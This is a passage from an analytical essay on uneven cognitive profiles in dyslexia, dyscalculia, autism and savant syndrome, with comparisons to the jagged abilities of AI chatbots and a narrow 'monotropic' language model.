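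The simplest version of the rule subtracts a child's reading score from their IQ and diagnoses dyslexia if the gap is large enough. This is unfair because reading and IQ do not correlate perfectly, so children with high IQs tend to have reading scores closer to the average. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the rule requires a gap of 15 points. A child with an IQ of 130 has an expected reading score of 118, which is already a gap of 12 points. About 40% of children with an IQ of 130 would meet the rule, compared with 11% of those with an IQ of 100 and 4% of those with an IQ of 85. Some of the children with an IQ of 130 would be diagnosed even though they read better than four fifths of their classmates.

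Testers can correct this by comparing a child's reading with the expected score for that IQ, but the gap is still less reliable than either test alone. If both tests have the same reliability R, the reliability of the difference between them is

$$\frac{R - r}{1 - r}$$

If the tests have a reliability (R) of 0.90 and a correlation with each other (r) of 0.60, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only 0.75. Subtracting one score from the other combines the errors of both tests and cancels much of the real variation they share. A child whose true gap is 15 points would often have a measured gap of 8 or 22.

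With a strict cut-off, a small change in a child's score can change the diagnosis. In *Evidence That Dyslexia May Represent the Lower Tail of a Normal Distribution* (1992), Shaywitz, Escobar and colleagues found that only 7 of the 25 children they classified as dyslexic in first grade still met the definition in third grade. A model in which reading ability varies continuously, with no separate dyslexic group, predicted this result. Shaywitz and colleagues compared dyslexia to high blood pressure, which also comes in degrees.

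IQ is also a doubtful measure of poor readers' potential. Children who read little miss chances to learn words and facts, and many intelligence tests test knowledge of both. Poor reading could therefore lower a child's IQ over time and shrink the gap between IQ and reading ability that the definition requires.

The rule can also deny help to children who need it. *Do we really need a new definition of dyslexia*, a 2024 commentary, compares two children with the same reading score of 85, one with an IQ of 110 and the other with an IQ of 99. If reading and IQ correlate at 0.6, the first child is 1.75 standard deviations below the expected reading score and the second is 1.2 below. With a cut-off of 1.5, only the first would get help, though both read equally badly. According to the commentary, IQ does little to predict how well children respond to reading lessons, but the discrepancy definition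 may still be useful for choosing research participants.

Brain imaging gave critics further evidence. In *The brain basis of the phonological deficit in dyslexia* (2011), Tanaka and colleagues scanned 131 children, including poor readers with high and low IQs, during a task that involved processing speech sounds. Both groups of poor readers had similarly reduced activity towards the back of the left side of the brain. Simos, Rezaie and colleagues (2014), in *Does IQ affect the functional brain network involved in pseudoword reading*, used a different scanning method on 127 students, 65 of them poor readers, and reached a similar conclusion. Together with the groups' similar response to teaching, these results make the IQ gap look much less important. They do not prove that the groups have the same disorder, since different causes could reduce activity in the same place.

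Some evidence still suggests that IQ matters. *Developmental Trajectories for Children With Dyslexia and Low IQ Poor Readers* reports that awareness of speech sounds developed atypically in dyslexic children but was only delayed in poor readers with low IQs. The pattern was reversed for verbal short-term memory and rapid naming. *Shared temporoparietal dysfunction in dyslexia and typical readers with discrepantly high IQ* (2016) links dyslexia to children who read about as well as their classmates but much worse than their IQs would predict. A definition based only on reading scores would miss these children.

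Ferrer and colleagues (2010), in *Uncoupling of Reading and IQ Over Time*, found that reading and IQ development were linked in typical readers, but they could not detect such a link in dyslexic readers. They used data on 445 Connecticut schoolchildren whom researchers followed for 12 years, according to Medical Xpress' *Dyslexia defined* (2009).

This finding is especially relevant to Karpathy's claim that human abilities are coupled, because it suggests the coupling can weaken for one skill in some people. However, dyslexic readers are a minority of schoolchildren, and a link between IQ and reading is harder to detect in a smaller group. Ferrer and colleagues took their result as support for the idea that dyslexia is an unexpected difficulty. The result also fits Tanaka's, because if the same weakness with speech sounds can limit reading at any IQ, a dyslexic child's IQ will be a poor predictor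 of how their reading develops.

The discrepancy definition has lost most of its official support. United States federal law has not required a discrepancy for special education since 2004, according to the International Dyslexia Association's *Time to Revisit Reading Discrepancies in Twice Exceptional Students*. The DSM-5, the main American diagnostic manual, has also dropped the requirement. But the World Health Organization's ICD-11 still requires reading to be below the level expected for the person's age and intellectual ability.

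Julia Carroll and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements anonymously, see one another's answers and then rate revised statements. Fifty-eight academics, teachers, psychologists and people with dyslexia took part, and the researchers required 80% agreement to accept a statement. They defined dyslexia as a set of processing difficulties that affect learning to read and spell, exist on a continuum and have many causes. Under this definition, literacy should be weak relative to age, teaching and other attainments, but a gap between reading and IQ is neither necessary nor sufficient for a diagnosis.

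Most of the panel came from England, and agreement among experts is not independent evidence. The psychologist Julian Elliott goes further, arguing that there is no meaningful way to distinguish dyslexic children from others who struggle to decode words. Protopapas (2019), in *Evolving Concepts of Dyslexia and Their Implications for Research and Remediation*, describes a shift from treating dyslexia as a cause of poor reading to using the word as a label for it. If the word is just a label, Percy's case still shows that a person can read very badly while reasoning normally, but it doesn't show that he had a distinct disease.

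### How often the difficulties occur alone

Estimates of how many people have dyslexia range from about 5% to 20%, mainly because researchers choose different cut-offs. *Children With Dyscalculia Show Hippocampal Hyperactivity During Symbolic Number Perception* puts the usual range for dyscalculia at 3.5% to 6.5%. It also cites a survey in which about 6% of children had dyscalculia but only 1.8% had it without another disorder, such as dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

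Butterworth estimates that 40% of children with reading difficulties also have difficulties with maths. *From Schools to Scans* reports that between 17% and 66% of people with dyscalculia also meet the criteria for dyslexia. The range is wide partly because the overlap depends on where researchers set the cut-offs.

Ordinary correlations between abilities would produce an overlap nearly as large as 40%, so the two conditions need not have a special connection. Suppose reading and arithmetic correlate at 0.6, scores follow a bell curve, and testers diagnose the lowest 7% on each. About 34% of the children with one difficulty would then also have the other, compared with 7% if the skills were unrelated. Because human abilities are correlated, someone who is very bad at one school subject is likely to be bad at another, but most children with one of these two difficulties still don't have the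 other.

People with dyslexia do not usually seem to have an exceptional talent that makes up for it, either. The Delphi panel found little evidence that dyslexia brings creative or visual advantages. One meta-analysis found that dyslexic groups did somewhat worse than others on visual and spatial tasks, though their scores also varied more.

### The multiple-deficit model

Dyslexia and dyscalculia often occur together, and people with the same diagnosis differ from one another. Both facts would be hard to explain if a phonological deficit were the only cause of dyslexia and a number deficit the only cause of dyscalculia. In 2006 the American psychologist Bruce Pennington proposed a multiple-deficit model, in which many genetic and environmental influences affect several mental processes, and each disorder results from a combination of weak processes. Some weak processes contribute to more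 than one disorder, so disorders often occur together.

A simplified example with invented weights shows how this works. Let P be a child's standard score for processing speech sounds, N for understanding number and S for general processing speed, and suppose the three are unrelated:

$$\text{reading} = 0.8P + 0.6S, \qquad \text{arithmetic} = 0.8N + 0.6S$$

A child with P at −2 and average scores for everything else would score −1.6 in reading and 0 in arithmetic. A child with P at −1, S at −1.5 and an average N would read about equally badly, at −1.7, but would also score −0.9 in arithmetic. A reading test alone could not distinguish the two children.

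The model accounts for both isolated and combined difficulties, and the Delphi panel strongly supported the idea of multiple causes. But the model is so flexible that researchers can explain almost any profile by adding another process. It can be properly tested only if they specify in advance which processes two disorders share. Landerl and colleagues' results suggest that dyslexia and dyscalculia may not share a problem with number processing. Children with both difficulties had much the same number problems as those with only dyscalculia, while those with only reading difficulties had almost no number problems.

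### University students with learning disorders

*What Lies Behind Diagnostic Labels* (Zonca, Bizzaro and Girelli, 2026) tested how isolated such difficulties are in academically successful people, using the records of 166 students with diagnosed learning disorders at a university in Milan. Of these, 79 had mainly reading difficulties, 24 had mainly arithmetic difficulties and 63 had both. Their average scores on the Wechsler tests were as follows.

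| | Reading | Arithmetic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 109 | 109 | 104 |
| Visual reasoning | 113 | 99 | 105 |
| Working memory | 96 | 90 | 83 |
| Processing speed | 98 | 98 | 94 |

The students also had a weakness outside reading and arithmetic. Across all of them, reasoning averaged 108, while a combined score for working memory and speed averaged 92. University students tend to reason well, so their other scores should be somewhat closer to 100, but this explains only a small part of the gap. If the two scores correlated at 0.6, a group averaging 108 on reasoning should average about 105 on the other.

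Part of it may come from the tests, though. The Wechsler working memory score includes mental arithmetic and repeating spoken digits, which are hard for people who have trouble with numbers or speech sounds, so a low score does not prove that such a student has a poor memory for everything.

These students were more uneven than the general population, but only by about a fifth to a quarter on two comparisons. The difference between verbal and visual reasoning had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, and the difference between working memory and speed had one of 16.9. The figure in the general population is about 13.4 if two indexes correlate at 0.6. Zonca and colleagues call high variability within each person the "true cognitive signature" of these students, which is too strong for a difference of this size in a study with no control group.

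The researchers excluded people with other neurodevelopmental disorders or reasoning scores below 85, and people with severe difficulties are less likely to reach university. Both factors should have produced a group with unusually isolated difficulties, but its members often had more than one.

### How writing systems change dyslexia

The same weakness can cause different problems in different languages. English spelling is irregular, so children who process speech sounds poorly tend to misread words. In languages with more regular spelling, such as German, they usually learn to read correctly but slowly. Chinese characters contain clues to meaning as well as sound, and dyslexic children who cannot use the sound clues rely too much on meaning. *Convergent and divergent brain structural and functional abnormalities associated with developmental dyslexia* reports that these children may mistake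 a character for one with a related meaning. The paper estimates that dyslexia affects 5 to 10% of people who use alphabets and 4 to 7% of those who use systems like Chinese.

*Trends in Dyslexia Research during the Period 1950 to 2020* describes how an international team led by Eraldo Paulesu tested dyslexic students in several languages and concluded that the underlying causes were universal. This may be too simple, since some children in Hong Kong have trouble reading either Chinese or English but not both. German's regular spelling may also help children become aware of speech sounds, which could explain why some dyslexic German children in *Distinct neural signatures of cognitive subtypes of dyslexia* had no phonological deficit.

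Dyslexia can therefore look more or less isolated, depending partly on what people in a society have to read. Butterworth points out that nobody is born with a specialized capacity for reading, which combines brain systems for language, vision and putting things in order. In a society without writing, Percy's difficulty might never have been noticed.

### What a comparable AI failure would look like

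One ability can clearly fail while most others stay intact. This is fairly common, though something else is usually weak too. A clever chatbot getting something easy wrong is therefore not enough to justify comparing its mistakes to dyslexia.

The failure should affect a whole skill and persist when testers reword the questions or repeat them later. The system's other abilities should be about as good as those of similar systems. It should also have had adequate training in the skill, since a child who cannot read only because they have had no lessons is not dyslexic. Ideally, researchers would find a weak underlying process that predicts which other tasks the system will fail, just as a weakness with speech sounds predicts trouble with made-up words.

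The model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger fails this test, even though its mistake sounds like Charles's. Charles had trouble adding, subtracting and shopping as well as comparing numbers. GPT-5.4's weakness in visual reasoning is a better candidate, but researchers would need to retest the model on different visual tasks and check whether similar models do much better.

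## Uneven profiles in autism and the neurodiversity account of them

Autism is a developmental condition in which people have difficulty with social communication and repetitive behaviours or restricted interests. Autistic people's scores are often uneven across several abilities, whereas in dyslexia one school skill is much weaker than the rest. FC, the man with absolute pitch, is autistic, and he did far better on Raven's matrices than his IQ would suggest. Psychologists disagree about what autistic people's high scores mean.

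### The block-design peak

In the Wechsler Block Design subtest, people arrange coloured blocks to copy a printed pattern. Many autistic people do better on it than on most other subtests. In 1993 the psychologists Amitta Shah and Uta Frith tested whether this is because autistic people easily see a pattern as separate pieces. They showed some patterns whole and others already divided into blocks. Dividing the patterns helped the autistic participants less than it helped the other participants, because the autistic participants were already good at the whole ones.

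*Review of Cognitive Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Takayanagi, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2021) found high scores on Block Design and low scores on Coding, a timed symbol-copying task, across four editions of the children's test.

But not all autistic people have this peak on Block Design. *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II* (Soulières, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) reports that people with Asperger syndrome, a former diagnosis for autistic people whose early speech was not delayed, usually do about as well on Block Design as their IQ would suggest. Their best subtests are verbal. *Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children-Revised Profiles in Children*, a small study of 36 children with ADHD, found that those with autistic traits did worse on Block Design than those without.

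### Higher scores on Raven's matrices

In *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence* (2007), Michelle Dawson and her colleagues gave 38 autistic children a Wechsler test and Raven's matrices. On average, the children scored 30 percentile points higher on Raven's than on the Wechsler test. Typically developing children had no such gap. According to a textbook from Macmillan, a third of the autistic children scored above the 90th percentile on Raven's, but none did on the Wechsler test. One child scored at the 24th percentile on the Wechsler test and the 94th on Raven's.

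Percentile points vary in size, so a gap of 30 can be moderate or very large. The 35th and 65th percentiles are about 12 IQ points apart, while the 68th and 98th are about 24 apart. The child who scored at the 24th and 94th percentiles had a gap of about 34 IQ points.

Language may explain much of the difference. Wechsler tests use spoken instructions and many require spoken answers, whereas people can take Raven's with almost no speech. *Autism-Specific Covariation in Perceptual Performances* compares the difference to one found in children with a hearing impairment. These children score in the average range on Raven's but in the range for intellectual disability on the Wechsler verbal scale, and nobody would conclude from the verbal score that they reason badly.

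The conference abstract *Intelligence Testing in Autistic Children Regarded As Very “Low-Functioning”* describes an extreme case, in which none of the autistic children could reliably complete any Wechsler subtest. But after brief training, 15 completed a version of Raven's Matrices for young children, and eight of those 15 scored in the normal range.

Dawson and her colleagues concluded that psychologists had underestimated autistic people's intelligence. Their conclusion assumes that Raven's is the better measure of intelligence. If understanding spoken questions is itself an important ability, the same results might instead show that autistic children have uneven abilities.

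Later studies found that the gap was smaller or absent in some groups. Soulières, Dawson and their colleagues tested 32 adults with Asperger syndrome. The adults averaged the 74th percentile on Raven's and the 47th on the Wechsler test, a gap of 27 points. But the comparison group also had a 12-point gap, so nearly half of the difference was not specific to autism. Among 25 children with Asperger syndrome, the gap was only 7 points, not significantly larger than other children's.

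Soulières and colleagues also describe a study by Sven Bölte that found a relative advantage on Raven's only in autistic people with IQs below 85. People chosen for a low score on one test tend to score closer to average on another, which could explain part of this advantage but probably not all of it, because low-scoring people with other diagnoses did not show it. Tony Charman and his colleagues found higher Raven's scores in a large population-based sample of autistic schoolchildren, so the effect is not limited to Dawson's participants.

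The choice of test matters even when it isn't Raven's. *Discrepancy between WISC-III and WISC-IV Cognitive Profile in Autism Spectrum* (Nader, Jelenic and Soulières, 2015) reports that autistic children's measured intelligence varies between tests much more than other children's does. *The intellectual profile of children with autism spectrum disorders may be underestimated* (Giofrè, 2019) compares a Wechsler test with the Leiter-3, a nonverbal intelligence scale, and raises the same concern. A single IQ score therefore summarizes an autistic child's abilities less reliably than a typical child's.

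### Average Wechsler profiles

Wilson (2024), in *Cognitive Profile in Autism and ADHD*, combined results from 1,842 people who took recent editions of the Wechsler tests. On average, autistic people scored in the normal range on verbal and nonverbal reasoning but about 13 points below the population average on processing speed. The table shows how far each group's other scores fell below its own nonverbal reasoning score.

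| | Working memory | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic adults | 5.8 points lower | 9.2 points lower |
| Autistic children | 7.6 points lower | 10.4 points lower |
| Adults with ADHD | 4.2 points lower | 3.6 points lower (not significant) |
| Children with ADHD | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People with ADHD thus had nearly flat average profiles, even though many psychologists associate ADHD with slow processing. The small differences may also have other causes. In *Discrepancies in Wechsler Adult Intelligent Scale III profile* (Takeda, Nakashima and Tsuji, 2020), 50 adults with ADHD had lower working memory and processing speed than a comparison group, but the differences disappeared after the researchers adjusted for IQ, depression or autistic traits.

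A newer meta-analysis of 31 studies, *Cognitive Profile of Autism and Intellectual Disorder in Wechsler's Scales* (Ferreira, Silva and colleagues, 2026), found much the same pattern in autism. Autistic people without an intellectual disability averaged 98.7 for verbal comprehension, 100.2 for perceptual reasoning, 92.3 for working memory and 88.1 for processing speed.

"Processing speed" may be a misleading name for the weakness. The Wechsler speed tests also require people to scan a page, control a pencil and decide how carefully to work, so someone can be slow at copying symbols without thinking slowly. In *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence III*, Barbeau, Soulières and colleagues (2013) instead used inspection time, which measures how briefly someone can see a simple image and still judge it correctly. Wilson cites their work as a sign that autistic people may be relatively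 good at this.

Undiagnosed ADHD may also account for some of the weakness. Only 1% of the people in Wilson's meta-analysis had both diagnoses, but another meta-analysis found that 40% of autistic people met the criteria for ADHD. *Cognitive and emotional profiles in children with ASD, ADHD, and comorbid presentations* (2026) reports that children with both conditions had lower working memory and speed than children with autism alone. In *Neurocognitive endophenotypes in neurodevelopmental disorders* (2026), autistic children had poorer working memory than typical children but did not differ significantly from them in speed.

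### How uneven individual autistic people are

A group's average profile can be much flatter than the profiles of the people in it, because one person's peak cancels out another's dip. The four averages that Ferreira and colleagues report have a jaggedness index (J) of 0.32. If indexes correlate at 0.6, a typical person's four scores have a J of about 0.55.

To estimate how uneven autistic individuals are, suppose they vary around their group's average profile as much as other people vary around theirs. The two sources of unevenness then add up:

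$$E(J^2) \approx (1-0.6)\times\frac{3}{4} + 0.32^2 \approx 0.40$$

This gives a typical J of about 0.64, which is 16% higher than other people's. The Milan students with learning disorders were more uneven than other people by a similar amount.

A modest difference in averages can make large gaps considerably more common. Under the same assumptions, about 14% of the general population have a gap of at least 20 points, in either direction, between nonverbal reasoning and processing speed. Among autistic adults, whose speed averages 9.2 points below their reasoning, the figure would be about 22%. Wilson describes two small studies in which large gaps between indexes were about twice as common among autistic adults as in the general population. If the studies are right, autistic people's abilities are somewhat more uneven than their average profile alone implies.

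Autistic people's abilities still correlate with one another. Raven's scores correlated with Wechsler IQ at 0.49 among the autistic children in Dawson's study and at 0.70 among the adults with Asperger syndrome, compared with 0.53 among the adults without autism. Autism therefore seems to add a shared pattern of strengths and weaknesses without removing the usual correlations between abilities.

### Three explanations

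#### Weak central coherence

Uta Frith proposed that autistic people are less inclined than others to combine details into a whole, a tendency she called weak central coherence. This tendency would explain the block-design results, because someone who doesn't see the pattern as a single shape has less need to break it up. Some researchers also use it to explain slow processing, arguing that autistic people take longer to fit information together.

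The Raven's results are harder to explain this way. The more complex items in Raven's require people to work out several rules and combine them. *Functional Alterations in Neural Substrates of Geometric Reasoning* notes that many researchers thought autistic strengths were limited to basic perception and came at the expense of combining information. In a brain-scanning study that Soulières and colleagues describe, autistic people were as accurate on Raven's as non-autistic people with the same Wechsler IQ, and faster. Their speed advantage was 23% on easier items and 42% on complex ones. If autistic people had trouble combining information, this advantage should have shrunk as the items became harder.

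Matching the groups by Wechsler IQ probably favoured the autistic participants, because their IQs may have underestimated how good they were at Raven's. The study is therefore better evidence that these participants could combine information well than that autistic people in general do it faster.

#### Enhanced perceptual functioning

Laurent Mottron, a psychiatrist in Montreal who worked with Dawson and Soulières, offers a different explanation. He thinks perception is stronger in autistic people and plays a larger and more independent part in their reasoning. On this view, autistic people can see the whole pattern but can also ignore it when the details matter more. The brain scans fit this explanation, since the autistic participants had more activity in visual areas and less in parts of the frontal lobes. Autistic children who did well on Block Design also tended to do well on Raven's,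 with a correlation of 0.57.

Among children with Asperger syndrome, Raven's scores correlated at 0.75 with verbal IQ but only 0.38 with performance IQ, which suggests that visual perception was not the main source of their success. Among adults with Asperger syndrome, the pattern was reversed, with correlations of 0.56 for verbal IQ and 0.80 for performance IQ. Soulières and colleagues therefore suggest a broader explanation, that mental processes in autistic people work unusually independently of one another and can produce either visual or verbal strengths. This explanation covers more cases but makes it harder to predict a particular person's strengths.

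#### Monotropism

Dinah Murray, Mike Lesser and Wendy Lawson proposed that autistic people concentrate their attention on a few interests at a time, a tendency they called monotropism. Most people spread their attention more widely. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, put the idea into symbols. Let A be a person's total attention, f(d) the amount they give to interest d, and D* a small subset of all their possible interests. Their attention is monotropic if

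$$\sum_{d \in D^*} f(d) \approx A$$

A person who gives nine of their ten units of attention to trains is monotropic, unlike someone who divides the ten equally among ten interests. The definition doesn't specify how few the interests must be or how much of the person's attention they must take up, so monotropism is a matter of degree.

Monotropism explains well why an autistic person might know an extraordinary amount about one subject and find it hard to stop thinking about it. It may also help explain some savant skills. But it doesn't obviously predict a peak on Block Design, because few people have a special interest in arranging coloured blocks. Wechsler tests are poor evidence for or against the theory, since they use the same tasks whatever the person cares about. A more informative study would test autistic and non-autistic people on equally difficult tasks inside and outside their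 interests, and see whether the difference is larger for autistic people.

Monotropism is also compatible with the other two theories. Someone might have unusually strong perception and also concentrate on few interests.

### The neurodiversity account

Neurodiversity is the idea that autism, ADHD, dyslexia and similar conditions are part of normal human variation. According to Science News' *Hidden Smarts*, Mottron similarly regards autism as a variant of healthy brain development. Dawson, who is autistic, was one of his co-authors on the Raven's research.

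In a 2020 review of neurodiversity at work, the psychologist Nancy Doyle used "spiky profile" to describe large, statistically significant gaps between a person's strengths and weaknesses. She contrasted it with the flatter profile of a "neurotypical" person. The term is now common in advice to employers. Wilson also calls the average autistic profile "spiky".

Supporters of this account often treat ability as a fit between a person and a setting. An autistic programmer who reasons well but works slowly may do badly in a timed interview and very well at the job. On this view, the programmer's difficulty comes partly from the interview, and the employer can remove it by allowing more time. Wilson recommends extra time for autistic people with slow processing.

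A more ambitious claim is that psychologists are wrong to use the average person as the standard. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* calls for valuing diversity over typicality and criticizes unfair comparisons with test norms. Part of this claim is clearly right, because an average describes what is common, and being unusual isn't the same as being ill. If testers used autistic people as the reference group, the average autistic profile would be flat and the average non-autistic person would have a peak in processing speed.

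But norms are useful for finding out who needs help. An exam board has to set a time limit, usually one that suits most candidates. Comparing candidates with the average shows which of them will struggle to finish. So the average can be a reasonable guide to where someone will have difficulty without being an ideal that everyone should try to reach.

### Objections and replies

Healthy people often have large gaps between their abilities too, which is a problem for treating a spiky profile as a sign of neurodivergence. A gap can be statistically significant, meaning that measurement error is unlikely to explain it, and still be very common. If any significant gap made a person neurodivergent, a large share of the population would qualify.

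Defenders can correctly reply that, on average, autistic people's gaps are more often large and tend to be in the same places. But Wilson concludes that this pattern of scores is neither sensitive nor specific enough for diagnosis, since many autistic people don't have it and many people with other conditions do.

Some autistic people also have flat profiles, which group averages don't show. If the gap between reasoning and speed scores varies as much among autistic adults as among others, about a quarter of autistic adults do at least as well on speed tests as on nonverbal reasoning. An employer who assumed that every autistic applicant worked slowly and had a gift for patterns would often be wrong. *Comparison of cognitive ability and its distribution* (2026) found that verbal and perceptual scores followed a bell curve in men with ADHD but not in autistic men, so an average may describe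 autistic individuals especially poorly.

Wilson points out that averages can hide uneven profiles too. A group's average profile could be flat because its members have flat profiles, or because their profiles are very uneven in different ways. So the nearly flat averages in ADHD do not prove that people with ADHD have flat profiles. Researchers would need each person's scores to find out, and meta-analyses usually have only the averages.

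The most serious objection is that talk of strengths and spikes can understate disability. According to Ferreira and colleagues, about 26 to 30% of autistic people also have an intellectual disability or a similarly low IQ. In the three samples of such people they analysed, average scores were at least 2 standard deviations below the norm on every index. Most of the studies in Wilson's meta-analysis excluded people with low IQs, so the familiar picture of normal reasoning with slow processing comes mainly from autistic people who are less disabled.

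One reply is that the tests make some autistic people look more disabled than they are. Some children who could not complete a Wechsler subtest scored in the normal range on Raven's, which supports this view. But seven of the 15 children who completed Raven's scored in the range for intellectual disability. A good Raven's score also doesn't mean a child can dress, travel or live independently. In one study that Wilson reviews, autistic children's nonverbal scores correlated at only about 0.2 with their daily living skills.

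Another reply is that treating ability as a fit between person and setting does not deny disability. Someone who needs constant care fits very few of the settings that people could realistically provide, which is a severe disability by any definition. So extra time or a quieter room will be enough for some autistic people and far too little for others. The spiky profile is a useful description of some people in the first group, but a poor one of autism as a whole.

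### Monotropic AI

Leitão Filho and colleagues use monotropism as a model for designing AI. They call general-purpose chatbots "polytropic" because developers train them on text about almost everything. A monotropic system would instead concentrate on one narrow subject, where it could be more reliable.

Their example is Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on 60,000 computer-generated problems about how rotating shafts bend and wear out under load. On 6,000 similar problems, all of its answers had the right structure and passed automatic numerical checks. On the hardest level, though, it stopped correctly only 85% of the time. When they asked it about history or literature, it produced repetitive nonsense.

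The paper borrows two ideas from the theory of autism. The first is that a limited resource achieves more when it is concentrated, which the paper applies to a model's capacity instead of a person's attention. The second is the neurodiversity movement's argument that specialization is a difference, not a defect, so people should judge a mind by how well it suits its task.

Leitão Filho and colleagues call monotropic AI a "functional analogy" to human monotropism and "not a cognitive model in the strict sense". They note that human monotropism develops in a brain and interacts with emotion, motivation and the body, whereas engineers choose what a model specializes in. Both involve a trade-off between breadth and depth, but the experiment does not show that autistic people and Mini-Enedina specialize for similar reasons.

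Even the functional similarity is loose. An autistic person who thinks mostly about trains can usually also hold a conversation, cook and learn something new, and their reasoning scores are likely to be within the ordinary human range. Mini-Enedina can only analyse shafts, and in this respect it is more like a pocket calculator. Monotropism is also about where people direct their attention, while Mini-Enedina's limits come from what its makers left out of its training.

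The claimed benefit of specialization is uncertain too. Like Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialization, the argument assumes that subjects are mostly independent, but Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that learning about beams can help with learning about plates. No engineer assessed Mini-Enedina's answers. The study also did not compare it with a general model given the same extra training, so the results don't show that being narrow made it better.

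The paper also has little bearing on why chatbots are jagged, since their makers trained them broadly and they are uneven anyway.

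## Savant skills: one ability far above the rest

A savant skill is an ability far above the general level of a person with a developmental disability or a brain injury. It is the most extreme kind of unevenness in human ability, and Schneider had it in mind when she called chatbots "savant systems". Most savants excel in music, drawing, mental arithmetic, memory for facts, or calendar calculation (naming the weekday of a past or future date). *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant* estimates that about half of savants are autistic and that there are four to six males for every female. Older papers use the offensive term "idiot savant".

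Some of these skills are remarkable only in comparison with the person's other abilities. FC's best score on an intelligence test was only slightly above the population average, but his perfect score at naming musical notes would be remarkable in anyone. Researchers call a savant skill prodigious if it exceeds what the general population can do. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Stephen Wiltshire, an autistic artist who draws very detailed cityscapes from memory.

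### How common savant skills are

In a survey that the psychologist A. L. Hill reported in 1977, staff at American institutions for people with intellectual disabilities knew of roughly one savant for every 2,000 residents. Estimates for autistic people are far higher. *The savant syndrome* (2009) puts the rate at up to 1 in 10. In *Savant skills in autism* (2009), Howlin, Goode and colleagues asked the parents of 137 autistic people, whose average age was 24, about outstanding skills. Hughes and colleagues cite that study for a rate of up to 37%. Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children* says published estimates range from 10% to 63%.

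Part of the difference between Hill's figure and the others is probably real, because savant skills seem to be more common in autism than in other disabilities. But the methods differ too. Staff who look after hundreds of residents may never learn that one of them can name the weekday for a given date, while parents have years to notice a talent and may overrate it.

The number of disabled people who count as having a savant skill also depends on the definition, as Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014) point out in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*. Even a healthy person's best score is usually well above their own average, so a large share of disabled people might qualify if researchers counted every such peak as a savant skill. Very few would qualify if the skill also had to be well above the population average.

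Some savants could just be the extreme end of ordinary variation. Suppose a skill correlates with IQ at 0.6 and scores follow a bell curve. About 1 in 32,000 people with an IQ of 70 would then be at least 2 standard deviations above the population average on that skill. If the correlation were only 0.3, as it might be for a musical skill, the figure would be about 1 in 300. Hill's rate lies between the two. This does not explain calendar calculation well, though, because hardly anyone practises that skill and scores on it would not follow a bell curve.

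### The regularities of the calendar

Calendar calculation is the savant skill that researchers understand best, since every answer is either right or wrong and the calendar has a simple structure. An ordinary year has 365 days, which is 52 weeks and one day, so each date moves forward one weekday from one year to the next. It moves forward a second day whenever a 29 February comes in between. Any 28 years in a row normally contain seven leap days, which gives a total shift of

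$$28 + 7 = 35 = 5 \times 7$$

days, or exactly five weeks. The calendar therefore repeats every 28 years. For example, 4 December 2026 and 4 December 2054 are both Fridays.

This rule fails across most turns of the century, because years such as 1900 and 2100 are not leap years. But weekdays do repeat every 400 years. A date moves forward one weekday each year and one more for each leap day, and 400 years always contain 97 leap days, so the total shift is 497 days, or exactly 71 weeks. In *A Further Account of the Idiots Savants, Experts with the Calendar*, Horwitz, Deming and Winter (1969) studied twins who could name the weekday of a date in any year. They concluded that the twins subtracted multiples of 400 years. For 4 December 6026, this method gives 4 December 2026, which falls on the same weekday.

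The calendar also has patterns within a year. In an ordinary year, January and October begin on the same weekday, as do September and December. Only 14 calendars exist, because a year can begin on any of seven days and either is or isn't a leap year. Someone who memorized all 14, and knew which years use which, could answer any calendar question without doing arithmetic.

### What response times and errors show

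Few savants can explain how they do it, so researchers have had to infer their methods. In 1983, O'Connor and Hermelin asked eight savants about dates in five years between 1963 and 1993 (*Idiot savant calendrical calculators*, 1984). The savants answered fastest for 1983, and they were slower and made more mistakes for dates further in the past or future. O'Connor and Hermelin concluded that memory alone could not explain the skill. But people probably look more at calendars for years close to the present, and that extra practice would also make those answers faster.

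Two years later, in a second paper called *Idiot savant calendrical calculators*, Hermelin and O'Connor (1986) tested directly whether savants used three calendar rules. Every savant could use at least some of them, and the more able ones could use all three. Hughes and colleagues describe another sign of rule use: savants name the weekday of 1 November faster if the previous question was about 1 March, which falls on the same weekday. Some of that gain could come just from giving the same answer twice.

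Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues (2012) avoided this problem by testing memory in *The structure of savant calendrical knowledge*. They showed savants lists of eight dates and asked them to recall as many as they could about a minute later. The savants remembered 6.3 dates on average when the dates were 28 years apart, such as 6 August 1913, 1941 and 1969, and about 4 when they were 11 or 17 years apart. All three lists were made up of sets of four dates that shared a weekday, so working out the weekdays would not have favoured the 28-year list. The savants had apparently learned to associate years that have the same calendar. They did not have the same advantage with a list of Easter Sundays, whose dates depend on the moon.

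Brain scans have not settled how much calendar savants calculate rather than remember. Heavey and colleagues cite research by Richard Cowan and Chris Frith in which one autistic person's parietal lobes showed similar activity during calendar questions and mental arithmetic. They also cite a scan of another savant whose brain activity looked more like memory retrieval. The two people may have used different methods. According to Jarrett (2009) in *Calendar calculating savants with autism*, Anna Dubischar-Krivec and her colleagues compared three autistic savants with three non-autistic calendar calculators. Their results suggest that savants mostly remember past dates but use some kind of rule for future ones.

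Savants' methods also seem to differ from a mathematician's. Tes reported that Cowan tested a professor who could match the best savants on dates as far ahead as the year 820,000. But when Cowan asked for years in which 1 March is a Wednesday, the professor struggled, while the abler savants had listed many in order. A formula that turns dates into weekdays is awkward to run backwards, whereas a memorized network of years and calendars works about equally well in both directions.

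### Where the skill stops

In *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, Kennedy and Squire asked a boy called DG and a man called RN well over a thousand calendar questions each. RN got 78% right for the years 1971 to 1999, taking about five and a half seconds per answer. For 2008 to 2020 he got only 16.5% right, barely better than the 14.3% expected from guessing.

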